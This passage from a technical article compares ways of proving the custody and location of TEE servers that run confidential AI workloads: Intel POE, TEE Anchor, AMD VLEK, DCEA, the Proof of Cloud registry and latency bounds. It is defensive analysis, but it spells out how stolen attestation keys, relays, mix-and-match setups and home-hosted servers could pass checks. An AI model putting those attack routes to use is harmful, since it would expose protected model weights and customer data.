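| Three services must agree | 1.00% |
| Any one of three services is enough | 6.8% |

The objection is correct for the last rule, under which each added service gives an attacker another way to get a false approval. If all the services must agree, adding one cannot make a false approval more likely, but the added service can still reject an uncompromised machine or fail to answer. If each of three services is unavailable 0.1% of the time, at different times, the bank cannot get approvals for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single service. Each service also sees the evidence, including chip IDs and firmware versions that an attacker could use.

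In this example, the second service removes most of the risk that adding services can remove, and the third removes almost none. The remaining 1% comes from the stolen chip key, because all the services check the same signature against the same maker's root and would all accept an attestation forged with that key.

Two signatures may also give less assurance than they seem to. In Intel's combined check, Intel's service verifies the processor and Nvidia's verifies the GPU. Each component is checked only once, so Nvidia's service won't catch a mistake about the processor. A second verifier would help the bank only if it examined the same processor evidence with separately written software and its own revocation lists.

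The bank could run one of the verifiers itself, which would keep that service's signing key out of outsiders' reach. How easy this is depends on the cloud provider. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Google's TDX machines produce standard Intel evidence, which anyone can check. Microsoft places its own software layer between the hardware and the customer's system, so the bank would have to check two certificate chains and a record of startup events. Amazon's Nitro evidence is simple to check, but it all leads to Amazon's own root key.

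Another option is to run the same workload with several operators and compare their outputs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that this improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. One honest operator is enough to reveal that another has returned a different answer, although for a language model the comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between honest machines. But every operator that holds a secret can also lose it, so a developer that sent its weights to three operators would give a thief three places to steal them from.

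## Proving who holds the machine and where it is

A guarded building is a good defence against TEE.fail and Battering RAM, but ordinary attestation evidence doesn't show whether the machine is in one. Flashbots, which builds blockchain systems that run in TEEs, says this gap exists because chip makers left attestation largely unchanged when TEEs moved from consumer processors to the cloud.

An attacker can exploit the gap without a stolen key. Google publishes the firmware binaries for its protected virtual machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, anyone can boot one on a TDX server in a basement and get evidence that looks exactly like that from Google's data centre. When the essay appeared, Google did not sign anything tying a TDX or AMD processor to its own buildings. The server's owner could therefore pass the bank's check with genuine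 signatures, then open the case and attack the memory.

New hardware addresses only some physical attacks. Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Intel makes no such claim about WireTap, which only reads memory traffic. It instead advises relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control.

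### Five ways to vouch for custody

Custody here means physical control of the machine. Each method below adds a custody claim to ordinary attestation and leaves the existing checks in place.

| Method | Who signs | What the verifier matches | Whom it must also trust | Platforms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | A processor, with a key that AMD certifies for one cloud provider | The provider named by AMD's certificate | The provider's guards and AMD's enrolment of providers | AMD | Enrolment with AMD |
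| Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The owner or a delegate | The platform's identifier | The signer and the owner's guards | Intel | One more signed document per server |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | The chip ID | That organisation | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | About 5 ms per check |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The provider certifies a security chip, which signs the host's state | A key and measurements that appear in both sets of evidence | The provider's guards and certificate service | Prototype on Intel TDX | About 300 to 550 ms per signature |
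| Proof of Cloud | Several members of an alliance | The chip ID in a shared registry | The members and the facility's guards | Intel and AMD | Verification and a vote for each registration |

None of these methods detects a device on the memory bus. They identify the party responsible for keeping such devices away, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust that party.

### Owners who sign for their processors

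In the simplest custody claim, an issuer signs a statement that links a chip ID to an organisation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's format for this statement, which contains the platform's identifier, the owner's name and the dates between which the claim is valid. The verifier first checks the evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the statement, byte for byte, and gives the owner's name to the relying party.

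The identifier is the Platform Instance ID (PIID). According to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, it uniquely identifies a platform with several processor packages and does not depend on the version of the trusted hardware and software. An owner can therefore install security updates without re-signing every server's endorsement.

The issuer and the owner can be different organisations, for example if a cloud company hires another firm to set up its servers. The bank has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept, because Intel does not vouch for owners. Otherwise, anyone could sign an endorsement naming a famous cloud company as the owner of a basement server.

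POE was only a specification until recently. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first release of a tool that extracts the identifiers from a platform's certificates and evidence. Bronk and colleagues describe open-source tools that also sign endorsements and check them against evidence. According to the essay on physical integrity, a later version of Intel's attestation software was expected to put the endorsement inside the evidence, so providers would not have to distribute it separately.

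Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a similar design called TEE Anchor that is not limited to Intel. An administrator checks the maker's signature and takes the chip ID from evidence or from the maker's certificate. The organisation then signs an ordinary X.509 certificate (the kind websites use) containing that ID. A bank, a cloud company or a group of volunteers could do this without the chip maker's permission.

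In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, 36% of the time for the ordinary check. On SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds, only 4.5% of the ordinary time, because the ordinary check included a call to a remote Microsoft service. Issuing a certificate took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because real hardware was not available. These steps take so little time that the main burden is keeping the list of machines correct for years.

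### When an endorsed machine changes hands

A provider that sells a server has to withdraw its claim to the server. TEE Anchor does this with a revocation list that the provider can update without waiting for the chip maker. Checking the list added less than a millisecond.

POE has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues rely on expiry dates and recommend a factory reset when a platform changes owner, so that the old endorsement no longer matches. However, Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, and the example in the draft runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If a provider sold that server in June 2028 and forgot to reset it, the buyer could pass as the provider for three years. An issuer can reduce this risk by setting shorter lifetimes, or by using a separate signing certificate for each group of servers so that it can revoke the whole group's endorsements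 at once.

Someone could also extract a server's attestation key, sell the server to a cloud company, and wait for the company to endorse the server. Sakurai leaves supply-chain attacks out of scope but suggests a factory reset when a server arrives, for the same reason as when one leaves.

### Why a key stolen from one chip cannot claim another's ID

Suppose a thief has extracted the attestation key from a second-hand chip, X, and wants to impersonate chip Y, which is in the provider's data centre. The thief can sign any report with X's key, but the report will pass the custody check only if it leads the verifier to Y's ID.

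On Intel hardware, the ID is in the certificate Intel signed for the platform. X's certificate contains X's ID, and the thief cannot change that ID without Intel's key. The thief could send Y's certificate instead, but its public key would not verify any signature the thief can make.

AMD puts CHIP_ID in the report itself, so the thief can write Y's number there and sign the result with X's key. The defence is again the maker's certificate, which the IETF describes as covering the key of one specific physical processor. The verifier therefore has to require

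$$\text{ID}_{\text{report}} = \text{ID}_{\text{maker's certificate}} = \text{ID}_{\text{custody certificate}}$$

and the thief's report fails the first comparison. A verifier that compared only the report with the custody certificate would accept it. Sakurai's design reads AMD's chip ID from the report after the ordinary check has passed, so that ordinary check has to include the comparison with AMD's certificate.

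The custody check doesn't stop a thief who steals the key of a chip on the provider's list, because all three IDs match. But it does mean that only keys from chips in the provider's buildings are useful, rather than keys from any genuine processor in the world, so the thief must get past the guards or bribe someone who already has access.

### AMD's key for a provider

AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) is a signing key that identifies the cloud provider, so the verifier doesn't need a list of chips. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) describes how AMD and the provider share a secret from which AMD derives the key. AMD encrypts the key for one processor and one firmware version, and the processor decrypts and stores it. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the certificate chain, in which an AMD root key certifies an intermediate key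 that signs the VLEK's certificate.

A virtual machine can choose whether the VLEK or the chip's own key signs its attestation report, according to *crypto*, a Linux kernel change that added support for loading VLEKs.

The VLEK hides which processor signed the report, but a thief could do more with it than with a chip's own key. It is derived from the provider's secret rather than the chip's, so servers of the same provider with the same firmware versions appear to share one key. A thief who extracted it from one server could then sign for all of them, and comparing chip IDs would not help because the certificate does not name a chip. A developer who fears such a theft more than the loss of privacy can ask for a report signed with the chip's own key and check the chip's ID against a list the provider has signed.

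Sakurai also points out that AMD intends the VLEK for cloud companies, and that AMD's documentation does not appear to let other organisations use it. A hospital or university with its own servers would need another method.

### Adding a second chip that the provider certifies

POE and TEE Anchor identify the machine's owner but do not check the software beneath the protected virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes DCEA to do both. DCEA uses the processor and a TPM, which here is a separate chip on the server's motherboard. The cloud provider signs a certificate for each TPM in its buildings.

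In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole physical server and the verifier does not trust the software on it. The exchange goes as follows:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and the software for a virtual TPM. The physical TPM records the measurements.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a digest of the new public key.
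3. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of that public key in its own evidence.
4. The verifier checks both sets of evidence and the provider's certificate, and confirms that the measurements of the virtual machine agree in both.

The method targets what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine on its own hardware but gets the TPM's signature from a genuine cloud server. Matching measurements alone would not prevent this attack, so the provider's certificate has to identify the physical machine, and the hash in step 3 has to connect the virtual machine to it.

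Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that accepted evidence comes from a single physical machine, assuming that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. A thief with an Intel key can forge them. The thief could run the approved software on a rented cloud server, have its virtual TPM sign the bank's nonce, and forge TDX evidence that contains the hash of that TPM's key. To catch this, the verifier also has to check that the processor's chip ID belongs to the same server as the TPM. The researchers suggest combining DCEA with POE. A provider that signed the chip ID and the TPM together would prevent this attack.

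Several attacks on TEEs work through a malicious hypervisor and need no physical access. A list of chips does not guard against them, because a rogue administrator could carry them out on a server with a valid endorsement. DCEA helps because changing the hypervisor alters the measurements and cuts off its access to the signing key.

In the weaker version, the customer rents only a virtual machine and the provider runs everything beneath it. The check then depends on the provider operating the virtual TPM honestly. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because a cloud company that attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation than it could gain. That argument is stronger for protecting a bank's prompts than for protecting model weights, which might be worth a great deal to a provider that also develops models.

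A signature took about 0.55 seconds on a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds on a virtual one. TDX evidence took 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own server, and comparing the measurements took another 0.2 seconds. The weaker version, which uses the virtual TPM and Google's cloud, therefore took roughly 0.6 seconds in total. The stronger version, which uses the physical TPM and the researchers' server, would take about 1.85 seconds if its steps ran one after another, but the server can produce the two sets of evidence in parallel.

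Sakurai compares these times with TEE Anchor's few milliseconds, but the comparison unfairly favors TEE Anchor because the TPM makes a new signature about the state of the host, while TEE Anchor checks a certificate signed earlier. He also makes a stronger objection, that a TPM adds ways to attack the system that are unrelated to the processor. DCEA also needs particular hardware and services. Of the five cloud companies that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google offered everything needed for both versions.

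Microsoft and Amazon already sign similar claims for their clouds. According to the essay on physical integrity, Microsoft's certificates for its virtual TPMs show that a machine runs in Azure, and Amazon's signature on Nitro evidence covers both the software and the operator. A bank that uses either service can get a custody claim now if it accepts that provider's own attestation system.

### The Proof of Cloud registry

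In all of these methods, one organisation makes the custody claim. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group formed mostly by blockchain companies, instead has several members check and sign each claim. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, describes a public registry of these claims that links chip IDs to the facilities where the servers run. The registry only allows additions, so no member can quietly rewrite its history.

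Registering a machine takes much more work than signing a certificate. Sakurai lists physical inspection by members, cryptographic proofs of web sessions, tamper-evident radio tags and DCEA among the methods, and says that each addition to the registry needs a majority vote. According to the essay on physical integrity, only the first of three planned levels was in operation. At that level, people verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. The second level would add DCEA, and the third would add continuous monitoring. The essay also reports finding no public way to query the registry.

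The alliance is most useful if a provider refuses to sign for its own machines, or if the bank does not trust the provider to do so honestly. However, a witness can confirm only what they saw on the day. A server that was in a locked cage in March may be in somebody's garage by June, with the same chip ID. The other lists of chips have this problem too, because moving a chip does not update its certificate.

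### Distance from response time

A verifier can test a machine's present position by timing its answers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the challenge and the answer each have to make the trip. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the measured round trip and $p$ the time the machine needs to produce its answer, the distance is at most

$$d \le \frac{v\,(t - p)}{2}$$

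With a round trip of 10 milliseconds and no processing time, the responder is at most $200 \times 10 / 2 = 1{,}000$ kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case the operator has a private radio link. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

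Now suppose the answer requires a signature from a virtual TPM, which takes 300 milliseconds to produce, and the verifier measures a total of 310 milliseconds. If the verifier does not know how long the signing took, it has to assume that the whole time was travel, and the limit on distance becomes 31,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the test cannot rule out any location.

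Subtracting 300 milliseconds for signing does not fix the test. If the operator's TPM finishes in 280 milliseconds, the 20 milliseconds saved let the machine be 2,000 kilometres farther away than the test should allow. A thief who has copied the key can sign on an ordinary computer in under a millisecond, which leaves nearly all of the 300 milliseconds for the signal to travel. TPM signing times also vary. Rezabek and colleagues saw more variation in physical chips than in virtual ones, and attribute it to protections that hide timing from attackers.

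The verifier can avoid the problem by keeping the slow signature out of the timed part:

1. The instance and the verifier agree on a random secret $s$. The chip signs evidence that includes a hash of $s$, however long that takes.
2. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge $c$ and starts its clock.
3. The instance returns $\mathrm{HMAC}(s, c)$, which takes microseconds.
4. The verifier stops the clock, repeats the test and keeps the shortest time.

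A distant machine cannot answer early, because it has not yet received $c$. The verifier may keep the shortest time, because one fast, correct answer is enough to prove that whoever holds $s$ is close. Congestion can only make a machine look farther away than it is, so an honest machine may appear too distant.

To check a machine's location by its response time, the verifier needs a computer of its own near the claimed location. Measuring from one computer places the machine somewhere within a circle, and measuring from several in different cities narrows this to the area where the circles overlap. Only a fast answer is informative, because an operator can delay every answer and make a machine in Frankfurt look as though it might be in Lisbon. The verifier can therefore show that a machine is outside Germany only by showing that it is close to somewhere else.

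Timing also limits a relay between distant machines, because forwarding the challenge takes time. But timing doesn't protect against a copied key. A thief can rent a small computer near the verifier's, put the stolen attestation key on it, and have it agree on $s$, sign the evidence and answer every challenge. That computer responds fast enough to pass while the prompts or weights go to another continent.

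Even if no key has been stolen, response time is far too coarse a measure of location to replace proof of custody. A memory attack works as well across the street from a data centre as 1,000 kilometres away. To place a machine within 10 metres, the verifier would have to detect a difference in round-trip time of about 67 billionths of a second, far less than the ordinary variation in a network or in the machine's own software. Rezabek and colleagues reject latency because of network noise. They also reject satellite and mobile-phone positioning, which need additional hardware and lack the required precision.

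### Proving a region, and locating AI chips

Some rules concern the country a machine is in rather than the building. *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (Flashbots, 2025) lists cryptographic links to known cloud machines and a rough estimate of location as two routes to the same goal. According to Rezabek and colleagues, certificates for virtual TPMs often already include the cloud region and zone. A bank that must keep its data in one country could use these fields if it trusts the provider.

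The exact location may be confidential, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest doing the comparison inside the protected virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no. The IETF internet draft *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs so that a workload can prove it is in a permitted zone without giving its coordinates. The proof hides the location from the bank, but it cannot correct a false location used to create it.

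Locating an AI chip for export control is harder than locating a workload, because the owner may have moved the chip and would then sign a false endorsement of its location. A regulator would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the owner, such as timed answers from the chip itself. Answers from the server's main processor would not be enough unless the evidence also tied the GPUs to that processor, because the owner could leave it in the permitted country and ship the GPUs abroad.

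A location rule must also specify how often the chip has to answer a location test and what happens if it doesn't. With monthly tests, a chip could spend almost four weeks elsewhere. A chip that stops answering may be in the wrong country, in a repair shop or behind a broken network link, and switching it off remotely would penalise the owner in all three cases. The rule's accuracy also depends on where the regulator can place its timing computers. A 1,000-kilometre limit would cover several countries in most of Europe, while a 100-kilometre limit requires a trusted computer within 100 kilometres of the chip and a round trip of no more than one millisecond.

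### What custody adds to each message

For message A, the bank wants to exclude machines that belong to outsiders. If it requires a custody certificate from its own provider, an attacker who has a genuine server, or a key stolen from one, can no longer pass as that provider. The bank should name the provider in its policy, because if it accepted a certificate from any reputable cloud company, an attacker could still redirect the bank's connection to a machine rented from a competitor of its provider.

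Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also helps against diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. If a relay needs the server's private key, guards can protect that key from physical attack. Sakurai explicitly excludes keys that leak in other ways, such as through a software flaw, which can happen without anyone entering the building. Custody therefore makes these attacks rarer, but the bank still needs to link the evidence properly to the connection.

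Custody also strengthens the GPU evidence indirectly. TEE.fail combined borrowed GPU reports with forged processor evidence. If the verifier accepts only processors in guarded buildings, the forgery fails, and the verifier can again rely on the measured software's evidence about the attached GPUs. An owner could also list the GPUs' identities in the same certificate for additional protection.

In message B, the outcome depends on who wants the weights and who controls the building:

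| Who requests the weights | Who controls the building | What a custody certificate achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A customer that rents cloud servers | The cloud provider | Keeps the customer and outsiders away from the hardware |
| A cloud provider that sells access to the model | The same provider | Excludes outsiders' machines, but not the provider itself |
| A customer with its own server room | The customer | Excludes outsiders' machines, but not the customer |

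In the last row, the certificate truthfully proves that the customer controls the server. That control is a risk to the developer, because the customer can attach a device to the server's memory at any hour without passing a guard. Checking the location does not help, because the server is where the contract says it should be.

The developer can ask for a custodian who is independent of the customer. A commercial data centre could hold the customer's servers in a locked cage and sign for them, but the customer would no longer have the machines on site. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify hardware on a customer's premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. They compare this to Apple's hardware-integrity programme for its own servers. With such an enclosure, the developer would mostly learn of an attack after it happened. To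 stop an attack, the enclosure would have to make the server erase its keys before anyone reached the memory.

A key broker can write the requirement into its policy by refusing any machine whose custodian is also the party requesting the weights. POE gives the broker the names of the issuer and the owner and leaves the comparison to the broker's own rules. A customer could get around a comparison of names by setting up a subsidiary under a different name, so someone has to find out who actually owns the data centre before adding its signing key to the list.
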